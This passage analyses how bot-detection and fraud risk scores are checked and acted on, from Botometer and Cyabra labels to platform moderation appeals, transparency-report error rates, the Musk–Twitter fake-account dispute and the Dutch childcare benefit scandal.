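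Trying several thresholds is a good idea, but averaging the results loses most of the benefit. If the share of bots fell from 55% at the lowest threshold to 42% at the highest, a reader could be fairly confident that the threshold didn't matter much. If it fell from 75% to 20%, the average would mean very little. It is better to report the result at each threshold and say whether the study's conclusion changes. A conclusion that holds at every threshold can still be wrong if Botometer gives high scores to the wrong accounts.

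That matters because the paper's main finding depends on the labels. After Twitter introduced measures such as suspending accounts and reducing the reach of misleading posts, the number of bots spreading these claims fell by an estimated 72–87%, while the number of humans didn't change significantly. Karami and colleagues conclude that the measures deterred bots but not people. If many of the accounts labeled as bots belonged to very active people, the measures deterred some people too.

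Botometer scored an account from its latest tweets, so the label for one that shared a false claim in 2013 may reflect its behavior years later. The third of accounts without a score included 14.2% that Twitter had suspended, and those suspended accounts may well have contained more bots than the rest.

### Reading the accounts before removing them

Berriche read the accounts before deciding whether to exclude them, which should be routine. She hand-checked 272 accounts that scored above 0.4 and suspected only 11 of being bots, so she excluded none.

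That is a precision of about 4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 7%. Automatically removing every account that scored above 0.4 would have discarded about 260 people to remove 11 suspected bots. It could also have distorted her results by removing many of the people she wanted to study. She found that the people who share false news are a small group who are unusually political and post a lot, and heavy posting can make a person look like a bot.

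Berriche may have missed some bots. Help Net Security's *Bots with good manners are better at fooling people on social media* (2026) reports an experiment by Surfshark, a privacy software company, in which 1,722 participants tried to tell human comments from AI-generated ones and caught only 40% of the bots. If Berriche had also caught 40%, her 272 accounts would have included about 28 bots, and the precision would still be only about 10%. She probably did better than Surfshark's participants, because a researcher can read an account's whole history, while they were judging comments in a simulated feed.

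Pew measured a precision of 82% at nearly the same threshold, and the difference in base rates could explain most of the gap. If 43% of Pew's accounts were bots, as its own count implies, then its precision and recall correspond to a false positive rate of about 14%. In a population where only 1% of accounts are bots, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 6%. Pew's sample included accounts that posted links to commercial and pornographic sites, and automation is probably much more common among those accounts than among French people arguing about politics. Pew also used an earlier version of Botometer, and its researchers were looking for accounts that appeared automated, which may be a looser standard than Berriche's. So a researcher who uses Pew's threshold on other accounts can't assume the same precision.

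### What the public looked up on Botometer

Members of the public also used Botometer. Elmas studied which accounts they suspected of being bots, using the tool's server logs from September 2020 to June 2023. To filter out researchers' programs, he dropped every user who had ever made more than 500 queries in a day, and then those who had made more than ten queries with a typical gap of under ten seconds, too short for anyone to read the results. He counted repeated look-ups of the same account by the same user on the same day as one check. That left 1,182,588 checks by about 139,000 users.

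For comparison, he used a 1% sample of all public tweets. The median checked account was almost four years old, about twice the age of the median account in the sample. It had 591 followers, compared with 154 in the sample. Usernames ending in a long string of digits were barely more common among checked accounts (9.6%) than in the sample (8.8%). The accounts people checked therefore don't fit the popular image of a bot as a new account with a name like John95197683.

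Checked accounts were more likely to post about politics, cryptocurrency or products for sale. K-pop fans, who post heavily and repetitively, attracted much less suspicion. This could mean that people suspect accounts for what they advocate, but Elmas points out that Botometer's users, who mostly checked English-language accounts, may rarely have seen K-pop fans.

The scores people got were often inconclusive. By convention, researchers read scores of up to 0.2 as clearly human and scores of 0.8 or more as clearly bot-like. Of the checked accounts, 31.5% were in the human range and 16.5% in the bot range, which leaves 52% in between. The logs don't record whether users then looked for other evidence or simply believed the score.

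Some users did leave comments. After seeing a score, they could label the account themselves as a human, a bot or a "cyborg" (a mixture of the two) and give a reason. Elmas analysed 5,710 of these responses, of which 62% said the account was human. The log doesn't record whether each user was objecting to the score, but the reasons show what sort of evidence people thought was relevant:

| Reason given | Users who said "human" | Users who said "bot" | Users who said "cyborg" |
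|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, such as "this is my account" or "I know her" | 87.8% | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| Posting behaviour, such as volume or timing | 9.8% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| Content, such as politics or spam | 6.0% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| The profile or links with other accounts | 5.7% | 22.3% | 39.5% |

(A language model sorted the reasons into categories. Elmas tested it on 120 comments against two other models, which mostly agreed with it.)

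People who called an account human mostly relied on knowing who was behind it, information that was unavailable to Botometer. That can be very strong evidence, although a bot's owner could make the same claim. People who called an account a bot often mentioned its posting rate, which was already included in Botometer's score. But some mentioned coordination between accounts, a change of owner, or scripted private messages, which a score for a single account largely doesn't capture.

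In August 2026, Elmas looked up the status of 5,000 of the accounts. The share that X (formerly Twitter) had suspended generally rose with the score, and varied from 6.5% to 23.3% between score ranges. X had suspended 22.3% of the 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general. The gap remained after he adjusted for the Botometer score and the number of followers, so a group's suspicions seem to provide some information that the score doesn't.

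This is decent evidence that the scores are better than random, but it doesn't establish their precision, because suspension is an unreliable sign of a bot. X's own systems may respond to the same habits as Botometer, such as very frequent posting, so both could wrongly flag the same people. High scores may also have led to some suspensions by prompting users to report the accounts. And someone had already thought each of these accounts worth checking, so the results may not apply to the accounts in a researcher's dataset.

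### Automated, fake, anonymous and coordinated accounts

Botometer is designed to measure automation. Commercial firms more often describe accounts as "fake" or "inauthentic", and journalists tend to call all of these accounts "bots". WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) covered a company's claim that up to one in four replies on X during parts of the race for governor of Georgia came from accounts it classified as inauthentic. The headline was about how often a bot was writing the comments, but people can also run inauthentic accounts.

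Four properties get mixed up in these stories:

- An *automated* account posts by means of a program. Many are harmless and open about it, such as accounts that post earthquake alerts.
- A *fake* account pretends to belong to someone who doesn't exist or who doesn't control it. A person may type every word.
- An *anonymous* account doesn't reveal its owner, who may be perfectly genuine.
- *Coordinated* accounts act together according to a plan. They may belong to real people using their own names.

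An account can have any combination of these. A paid troll with an invented name is fake but not automated, and a fan club that agrees to post a hashtag at noon is coordinated but not fake. Graphika's *(Don’t) Blame it on the Bots* (2025) notes that K-pop fans produced over 6 billion tweets in 2019, which can look like bot activity but was the work of real people. (Graphika sells its own analysis of online communities, so it has an interest in arguing that counting bots isn't enough.)

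The word "bot" can cause confusion because people use it both for automated social media accounts and for web crawlers, the programs that read pages for a search engine and don't post anything. After Ukrainian drones struck the data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in autumn 2026, President Zelenskyy said that social media had become less hateful because there were fewer bots. Mother Jones' *Drone strikes didn’t take out a Russian bot farm* (2026) explains that the measured drop was in web crawlers.

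Other users added precise-sounding details, such as a 56% fall in bot activity supporting the German party AfD. An analyst at Common Consultancy, a Scandinavian firm, tested the idea on the Facebook posts of 76 AfD politicians and 136 accounts that support Donald Trump's MAGA movement. He compared each post with what was normal for that account at the same post age, weekday and time of day. After the strikes, the AfD figures were between 8% below normal and 5% above, and the MAGA figures were 4% to 10% above, all within ordinary variation. He could check whether the predicted drop had happened without deciding which accounts were bots.

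### Cyabra's reports on Norway and Nepal

Cyabra is an Israeli company that looks for disinformation and fake profiles, and news organisations such as the BBC and *The New York Times* have covered its findings. In August 2025, less than a month before Norway's general election, Cyabra reported that 269 fake profiles on X were spreading criticism of the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The report included pictures of twelve posts with the names hidden, but each picture linked to the original post.

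Faktisk.no's *Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM* reports that the Norwegian fact-checkers followed the links and found that at least four of the twelve profiles were authentic. One belonged to Chris Vonholm, who used his full name and photograph. The fact-checkers found his contact details with a web search, and he confirmed that he had written the post, which called Støre a "pathetic little man". For another account, called only "Martin", they compared the owner's photographs of his neighbourhood with maps and satellite images, worked out his name and address within an hour, and got his confirmation too. They also tried to contact the probable owners of two other accounts, who didn't reply.

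Four mistakes in twelve examples make it hard to put much trust in the other 257 labels, but twelve examples are too few to give a precise error rate. If they were a random sample, four mistakes would be consistent with anything from about 10% to 65% of the labels being wrong. They probably weren't random, since a company would normally show its more convincing cases. The other eight profiles may be fake, or they may belong to people Faktisk.no couldn't identify.

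Faktisk.no repeatedly asked Cyabra how it verified its labels and requested the full list of accounts, but got no reply. In Cyabra's defence, four mistakes don't prove that there was no campaign, and Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, who studies influence operations at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, said that false positives are not unusual in large analyses. He mainly objected that Cyabra's report gave neither its methods nor its definition of a bot, so nobody could verify it. Other specialists do work with the company. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, lists Cyabra as a contributor, but that is little evidence that its labels in Norway were accurate.

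Cyabra's report on the September 2025 protests in Nepal met similar criticism. Cyabra classified 1,288 of 3,685 profiles on X as inauthentic and gave the share as 34% (it is closer to 35%). Some social media users then claimed that fake profiles had orchestrated the protests, though Cyabra hadn't said so. Ray (2025) explains in *Israel-based AI report on Nepal Gen Z protest comes under scrutiny* that Cyabra didn't define "fake" or "inauthentic" or release the list of profiles. It showed three screenshots of anonymous posts.

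Rajib Subba, a cybersecurity researcher and former senior police officer, told Ray that many people in Nepal stay anonymous to protect their jobs or their safety. If Cyabra counted anonymity as a sign of inauthenticity, its figure would be too high, and the error would be worst where people have the most reason to hide their names. Subba also objected that the report didn't establish whether the accounts were coordinated, which he considered the real threat.

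The profiles that Cyabra called inauthentic made up about a third of the sample but received 11.5% of the engagement, so on average each got about a quarter as much as an authentic profile. This suggests the opposite of Cyabra's claim that the fake profiles had a disproportionately large effect on the spread of key messages.

### Checking an account by hand

A corroborating check of an account usually looks at its identity, its timing, repetition in its posts, or its links with other accounts. Each kind of check is good at establishing different things:

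| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real person owns the account | Whether a program writes some posts, or whether the owner is part of a campaign | Minutes to an hour |
| Timing | A program does at least some of the posting | Whether the account is deceptive | Minutes, with the posts already downloaded |
| Repetition | Several accounts use the same text or arguments | Whether people copied them willingly | An hour or more |
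| Links with other accounts | A group consistently promotes the same posts | Whether its members are real supporters | Days |

Only the times for identity come from a documented case, the two owners whom Faktisk.no found. The others are rough estimates.

The identity check is the most independent of the score because it uses evidence the classifier doesn't have, such as a phone call. It works much better for clearing an account than for condemning one. Vonholm's confirmation established that he was a real person, but a failed search wouldn't have shown that he was fake, because he might just have been a private person. Working out an anonymous person's home address is also intrusive, and in a country like the one Subba describes it could be dangerous, so an investigator needs to keep the result confidential. Faktisk.no knew Martin's identity but published only his username.

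For timing, Sivertsen suggests looking for many messages within seconds, activity around the clock over a long period, or reposts of the same profiles at regular intervals. No single limit works, because a limit of 50 messages a day would catch many enthusiastic people, he says, while a limit of 1,000 would miss the more sophisticated bots. Graphika describes an account that claims to be American and posts at around 4 a.m. every day, but warns that no such sign is enough by itself. An American who works night shifts would also post at that hour. Botometer already uses timing, so an investigator who notices that a high-scoring account posts constantly may only have found the reason for its score.

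Repetition and links between accounts are more useful for finding campaigns. Ynetnews' *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* reports on an investigation by FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group, into more than 100 profiles that promoted the far-right party Otzma Yehudit. The group said that the profiles had AI-generated photographs, repeated one or two arguments under each post in many variations, and were all connected to a few genuine accounts tied to the party's campaign.

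If FakeReporter is right about these facts, they are good evidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated, but weaker evidence that they were automated. The researchers said only that the uniform wording raised a reasonable suspicion that AI was running the accounts, although the article calls them bots throughout. A search for identical text would have missed much of this because the wording varied, so somebody had to read the comments and notice that they made the same argument.

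Nobody can check every account in a large study this way. At five minutes each, Pew's 140,545 accounts would have taken one person more than six years. But researchers and journalists don't need to check them all. A reporter could have checked Cyabra's twelve examples in under two working days before repeating the claim, even if each had taken an hour, as Martin's did. Checking a random sample of 100 flagged accounts would take two or three weeks at an hour each, or about one day at five minutes each, and would estimate precision to within about ten percentage points.

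## How platform trust-and-safety teams act on scores

Platforms can use bot scores to close accounts, whereas researchers and journalists use them to support public claims. The platform staff who do this, usually called trust-and-safety teams, have data that outsiders lack, but they can review only a small fraction of cases themselves. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires large platforms to publish figures on this work. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU between January and June 2025, 105.4 million (97%) of them by automation. The other 3.3 million or so closures, roughly 18,000 a day, were not automated.

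### From sign-up to suspension

Facebook catches most fake accounts during registration. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023), which uses Facebook's data, reports that the company disabled 6.1 billion fake accounts in a single year, more than twice its number of active users. If the software blocks an honest person at this stage, they lose relatively little, because their account has no friends or photos yet.

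New fake accounts are hard to score because they have done so little. Among those that eventually befriend a real user, the median account sends 16 friend requests before a real user accepts one. Those requests give the platform some activity to score before the account has any real friends.

*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, an algorithm tested on Facebook that scores new accounts by whom they send friend requests to and who accepts. More than a third of Facebook users are at least 1.5 times as likely to accept one kind of request (real or fake) as the other. Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and five people who are each 1.5 times as likely to accept a fake request as a real one all accept a request from the same account. Each acceptance is weak evidence, but if the five decisions are independent, together they raise the odds that the account is fake from 5:95 to about 38:95,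 or from a 5% chance to about 29%. A reviewer who saw only the score wouldn't know that it came from other people's reactions.

Once an account is in use, Meta applies three main kinds of automation. Rate limits restrict how quickly an account can post or take other actions. Matching software looks for copies of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules. Classifiers estimate how likely an account or post is to break a rule, and then the software may do nothing, reduce a post's reach, remove it, or send the case to a person. Meta's description doesn't include the score thresholds for these actions.

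Platforms can also ask a suspicious account to prove that a person is behind it. In a court filing reprinted in *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), Twitter said it typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day during or shortly after creation. It also locked millions of accounts a week that couldn't pass a challenge, such as phone verification or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for programs). A challenge lets a wrongly suspected person clear herself quickly. But people fail challenges too, for instance after changing their phone number, so the number of locked accounts isn't a count of bots.

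Meta's software ranks cases for human review by how likely the material is to break the rules, how severe the possible violation is, and how fast the material is spreading. A post with a 30% chance of inciting violence could therefore come before a low-profile account with an 80% chance of being fake. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but some doubtful low-profile accounts probably wait a long time for a human decision.

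The number of reviewers limits how much a platform can send them, as it did at Bank of America. According to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026), TikTok's moderation staff for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review.

### What reviewers see

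Meta discloses a few of its reviewers' tools. Depending on the region, one tool may highlight slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, and pop-up notes explain what certain words mean. Meta doesn't say whether reviewers see the classifier's score or the reasons for it, so the public can't tell whether a Facebook reviewer who opens a suspected fake account is in the same position as the fraud analysts in the "data only" condition or those who saw a score.

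This gap matters because Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers and check their accuracy. If reviewers see the scores and defer to them, their decisions will make the classifiers look more accurate than they are, as in the earlier example of 100 flagged payments.

Meta has some protection against this. Before it fully launches a new classifier, the software records what it would have done on current cases, without doing it, and reviewers judge those decisions. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers. After launch, it tracks the number of appeals and how many succeed, and its engineers may investigate if the figures look abnormal. This tracking should catch a sudden breakdown, but it is less likely to catch a classifier that has been wrong about the same kind of person since launch, because successful appeals against those errors would already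 be part of the normal figures.

Researchers have rarely tested what professional moderators do with explanations. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, several of whom worked at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, measured how quickly moderators judged posts that might contain hate speech. Moderators often ignored generic explanations, which had no effect on their speed. Structured explanations reduced decision time by 7.4%, enough for a moderator to review about 8% more posts in the same time.

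That gain is modest, but it contrasts with the 2022 fraud experiment, in which analysts took longer to decide when they saw a list of features. This is possibly because a moderator can check an explanation of a hateful post by reading the post, whereas a fraud analyst may have to look through a customer's history to check whether an unusual delivery address matters. Reviewing suspected fake accounts is probably more like the fraud analyst's task. Calabrese and colleagues' main result is about speed, so it doesn't show whether moderators would notice a wrong label more often when given a reason for it.

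### Removing one account or a whole network

Scoring accounts one at a time can miss a campaign whose members each look ordinary. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian operation in which "creator" accounts posed as people such as political scientists and wrote material critical of Israel and US foreign policy, while "amplifier" accounts spread it. A classifier might score a fake political scientist's account that posts twice a day as normal, because the evidence against it is that the same people run the accounts that promote it.

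To remove a network, a platform needs evidence that the network's accounts work together deceptively, such as shared control or invented identities that keep promoting each other. This evidence can justify removing accounts whose individual scores are far below the threshold. An investigator can also clear accounts with high scores after finding that a suspicious-looking group is a genuine fan club.

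The mistakes are different as well. Suppose a platform removes 500 accounts that its classifier flagged, with a precision of 95%. It will wrongly remove about 25 people, and they will probably have nothing to do with each other. Now suppose investigators are 95% sure that a group of 500 accounts is a fake network. The expected number of wrongful removals is still 25, but in practice there is a 95% chance of no mistakes and a 5% chance of silencing a genuine movement of 500 people. (Real networks also pick up some genuine followers, whom the investigators have to separate out.)

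A platform can do much more checking when one investigation covers many accounts. Forty hours of work on a network of 500 accounts comes to about five minutes per account, and most of the evidence applies to all of them. But Meta removed 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in 2025, and investigators can't have examined each one. Presumably they identified the operations and software found most of the connected accounts, in which case a person still saw only a sample.

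### What happens on appeal

People whose accounts Facebook closes can ask for another review. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 3.8 million of these appeals in the EU and restored 861,537 accounts. The results differed greatly by the reason for closure:

| Reason for closure | Accounts closed | Appeals | Accounts restored | Restored, as a share of appeals | Restored, as a share of closures |
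|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 106.3 million | 2.84 million | 557,000 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 320,000 | 118,000 | 43,000 | 36% | 13% |
| Everything else | 2.1 million | 844,000 | 262,000 | 31% | 12% |

"Account integrity" presumably includes most of the fake accounts that Facebook catches at registration. Hardly anyone appeals those closures, so Facebook reverses very few closures in this category. The overall reversal rate of 0.8% therefore almost entirely reflects accounts like these. It is of little use to someone whose account Facebook closed for fraud, because Facebook reversed about 13% of fraud closures, 25 times the rate for account integrity.

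Some of the appeals and restorations relate to closures from earlier periods, and Meta notes that not every restoration corrects an error. Still, 13% is a lot for a penalty that cuts people off from their contacts and sometimes their income. The real share of mistakes could be higher, since users did not appeal 63% of these closures.

Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours to decide appeals, including appeals about posts. That speed helps people who get their accounts back, but it also suggests that reviewers or software seldom gather new evidence about a case.

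Users in the EU can then take the dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025. By March 2026, it had received more than 14,000, of which more than 5,000 were within its remit, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It was able to review the evidence in fewer than 150 and disagreed with the platform in 35% of those.

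In nearly all the other cases it closed, the platform had not supplied the material, so the Centre made a "default decision" in the user's favour. Its decisions aren't binding, and it doesn't consistently find out whether platforms carry them out. Many users therefore won their cases without anyone examining the evidence, and some may never have got their accounts back.

Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. This works for an account that posted a threat, but an account that looked like a bot because of its friend requests may have no offending post. This could be a common problem, since most of the eligible suspensions were for violations of platforms' account policies. Sometimes a platform sent only the user's profile description, which was of little use. To review a suspension based on a score, an outside body would need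 to see the behaviour that produced the score, or at least a list of the main reasons for it.

Like other success rates on appeal, the 35% doesn't measure how often suspensions in general are wrong, especially as platforms supplied evidence in so few cases. The growth in complaints is also weak evidence that wrongful suspensions have surged. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but it had started covering Instagram and suspended accounts between those months.

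Meta has acknowledged that a bug caused false positives to more than double for what it called a "very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Its summary doesn't state the dates, the number of people affected, or whether the software suspended accounts as well as removing posts, so outsiders can't tell which complaints from that time were due to the bug. More information may come from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board will examine for the first time how the company disables accounts.

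### Why published error rates are hard to compare

According to the European Commission, the DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. These figures usually cover every kind of rule-breaking, from nudity to spam, so they are only indirect evidence about bot and fraud scores. Even a single company's error rate depends heavily on what the company counts.

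Meta has published at least four figures for mistaken or reversed moderation:

| Figure | What it measures | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | Automated actions that Meta later reversed | Facebook and Instagram, EU report for the first half of 2025 |
| 4% | Flagged cases that didn't break the rules (one minus precision) | Facebook, EU report for the second half of 2025 |
| About 9% | Enforcement that was mistaken (one minus "enforcement precision") | Facebook worldwide, first half of 2026 |
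| Less than 0.1% | All content that Meta removed by mistake | Facebook and Instagram worldwide, late 2025 |

The last two figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and its *Integrity Reports*. They are compatible, though they look very different. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the share of content removed for breaking the rules at less than 1%. If Meta removed 1% of all content and a tenth of those removals were mistakes, it would have wrongly removed 0.1% of all content. Users produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million mistakes.

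Meta calls the 4.1% an "automation overturn rate" and describes it as only a rough indicator, since some mistakes are never reversed. For ordinary Facebook content, Meta also reports the rate by language, and it ranges from 5.9% for Slovenian to 23.1% for Italian and 24.7% for Maltese. The rate is above 4.1% in all 24 languages, so the overall figure must include a lot of material that isn't in the language table, perhaps Instagram posts or spam with no recognisable language. An Italian user who reads that Meta reverses 4.1% of its automated decisions would get much too favourable an impression of how it handles posts in Italian.

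From July 2025, the EU required platforms to use a common template that includes accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results from eight platforms. Together, the three measures also reveal roughly what share of the test cases broke the rules. If that share is b, then:

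1 − accuracy = b × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The first term in the brackets represents missed violations and the second represents wrongly flagged cases. Solving for b gives the last column below, which Trujillo and colleagues did not calculate:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
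| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

(Some of the implied shares are rough because the platforms rounded their figures.)

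The platforms evidently ran very different tests. Facebook's precision of 96% is much more impressive than TikTok's 97.6%, because at most about 1% of Facebook's test cases were violations. If 96% of TikTok's test cases broke the rules, software that flagged everything would have a precision of 96%. TikTok, X and Pinterest may have tested mainly on material that people or software had already flagged. If so, their recall leaves out violations that nobody noticed, and Facebook's recall of 52% may look worse partly because its test was harder.

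YouTube would get the same 98.9% accuracy for users' content if it never flagged anything. Its recall of 0.15% is so low that the company may have defined recall in an unusual way. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of cases. Its precision and recall imply that at most about 11% of decisions were wrong, but an accuracy of 84% means that 16% were. Snapchat may have averaged each measure separately across countries or systems.

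The public records are also inconsistent about how much of the work software does. Platforms must send the EU a record of each moderation decision and the reasons for it, and Trujillo and colleagues compared these records with the platforms' summary reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but didn't mark any individual decision as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, even though it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared.

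Decisions about fake accounts are also difficult to find. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports, found that Facebook had put 70% of the decisions it made on its own initiative in an unclear "other" category. Across the eight platforms, about 240 million decisions in six months were put in that category. A separate error rate for closing suspected fake accounts would be much more useful than another overall accuracy figure.

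### How Musk and Twitter counted fake accounts

The number of accounts a platform removes doesn't show how many fakes remain. Meta (2026) reported acting on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fakes made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and about 5% in the fourth. Twitter published a similar estimate, which became the subject of a lawsuit when Elon Musk tried to withdraw from his $44 billion purchase of the company in 2022.

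Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts were fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", meaning accounts that used Twitter on a given day through a product that could show ads or that they paid for. Musk's *Defendants’ Verified Counterclaims* (2022) put the figure at 10% or more. The filings show that the two sides were counting different things:

| | Twitter's estimate | Musk's estimate |
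|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | A random sample of daily users, about 9,000 a quarter | Accounts that publicly tweeted, retweeted or liked |
| Evidence | Public and private data | Public activity in Twitter's "Firehose" data feed |
| Who or what decided | Several human reviews of each account | Botometer |
| Result | Fewer than 5% of daily users | About a third of visible accounts, extrapolated to at least 10% of daily users |

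Musk objected that Twitter checked only 100 accounts a day, less than 0.00005% of its users. This is a bad argument because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. With 9,000 accounts and a result of 5%, the margin of error is about half a percentage point.

His complaint about reviewers' standards was much stronger. The margin of error covers only chance in which accounts were sampled. If reviewers recognised only half of the fake accounts, a measured rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 8%, however many accounts they checked. Having several people review each account reduces careless mistakes, but they could all miss the same well-made fake. Twitter had told investors that its estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the true number could be higher.

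Musk's experts estimated that a third of visible accounts were false or spam, and he put visible accounts at about 30% of daily users. Multiplying the two gave him 10% of daily users. He called this a conservative minimum because he had counted none of the other 70% as fake. But the figure also depends on all of Botometer's positive results being correct and all the visible accounts being among Twitter's daily users.

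Both assumptions were doubtful. Twitter replied that the Firehose contained many accounts that the company didn't count as daily users, and that Botometer, which looks for automation, used different standards from Twitter's. Earlier that year, Botometer had rated Musk's own account as highly likely to be a bot.

The 10% minimum would be lower if some of the flags were wrong. At the 59% precision that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured on an earlier version of Botometer, it would be 5.9%. At the 4% precision that Gallwitz and Kreil found among accounts tweeting about vaccines, it would be 0.4%. Neither precision figure necessarily applies to Musk's data, but his estimate contradicts Twitter's only if at least 50% of the flags were correct.

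Twitter's method suited the question better than Musk's because it sampled the right population and its reviewers could use private data to judge accounts that never posted. But outsiders couldn't check the reviewers' work, whereas anyone with access to the same accounts could have repeated Musk's analysis. Public suspicion grew during the dispute, and Elmas found that checks of accounts on Botometer spiked most sharply around that time.

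Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, so the court never decided whose estimate was better. A fairly small test could have settled much of the argument. An independent team with access to Twitter's private data could have randomly chosen 500 daily users whom Botometer flagged and 500 whom it didn't, mixed them together, and judged each account without seeing either side's labels. The results would have shown how often each method was wrong on the same accounts.

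## How benefit-fraud investigators act on risk flags

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities began using a model to pick out childcare benefit applications that were likely to be wrong. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why a score was high. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked and what happened to families, drawing largely on investigations by the Dutch parliament and data protection authority.

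The model added points for each of several dozen risk factors that applied to an application, and the total was the score. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model's developers had compared correct and incorrect past applications, so a new application got a high score if it resembled the incorrect ones. Software automatically approved applications with low scores.

### What the Dutch officials could check

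A score without an explanation doesn't show an investigator what to check, so an official who opened a high-scoring file could only go through all of it or ask the parents for more evidence. Parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer, and the official may not have known what had produced the score either.

A thorough check of a whole file is dangerous when any mistake counts against the family. Suppose an application has to meet 20 requirements, and an honest family has a 5% chance of making a mistake on each. Then 64% of honest families will make at least one mistake (1 − 0.95²⁰). An official who expects to find something wrong usually will, and the mistake will seem to confirm the score.

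The model also estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, not that it was fraudulent. An official could then label the applicant a fraudster however small the error was. A family could therefore be falsely accused of fraud over a missing signature, even when the model had correctly flagged the application as inaccurate.

The authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model flagged the family for a check, without waiting for the result.

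### How much of the harm came from the model

The repayment rules were harsh. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received and stop future payments if a signature was missing from the childcare contract or the parents were late paying their own share of the costs. Poorer families owed more because the benefit covered up to 96% of their costs, compared with a third for the richest. If childcare cost €1,500 a month, a poor family could owe about €17,000 for one year and a rich one about €6,000.

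The authorities then applied a second threshold to parents they had labelled as fraudsters. Those who had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000 automatically got a further label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Nobody verified this label, and parents who had it couldn't repay in instalments. The authorities used the €3,000 limit to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly, so they judged intent by the size of a debt instead of by evidence.

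Families lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke up. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By June of that year, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

Amnesty International rightly doesn't blame the model for all of this. The harsh enforcement began in 2011, two years before the model. The authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for their detection methods, which gave them a reason to keep the money even when an accusation was wrong. And officials selected some families without using the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

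The rules and their enforcement seem to explain most of the severity of the harm. Without the model, a family that officials had selected by nationality would still have had to repay everything because of a missing signature. If the rules had been sensible, a family selected by the model would have gone without payments during the check and then corrected the mistake. The model helped determine which families were harmed, and it put non-citizens at greater risk. Dividing the responsibility exactly would require knowing how many of the affected families the model had selected.

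Applicants who weren't Dutch got higher risk scores, so it is hard to accept the Dutch government's statement to Amnesty that considering citizenship didn't make nationality a risk factor. Some of the officials might have objected if they had seen "not a Dutch citizen" listed as a reason for a high score.

### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can request an advance, which they later repay. Since 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a classifier to look for fraud in these requests. Before that, all applicants had to attend a face-to-face appointment.

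According to the Department for Work and Pensions' official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the classifier estimates the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. It uses characteristics of the claim and was trained on the outcomes of past advances. The department withholds most other details, including the type of algorithm and the number of cases, on the grounds that they could help fraudsters.

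The software sends high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews "all available and relevant information" and approves or declines the advance. The record doesn't specify what this information is or what the employee has to establish before declining.

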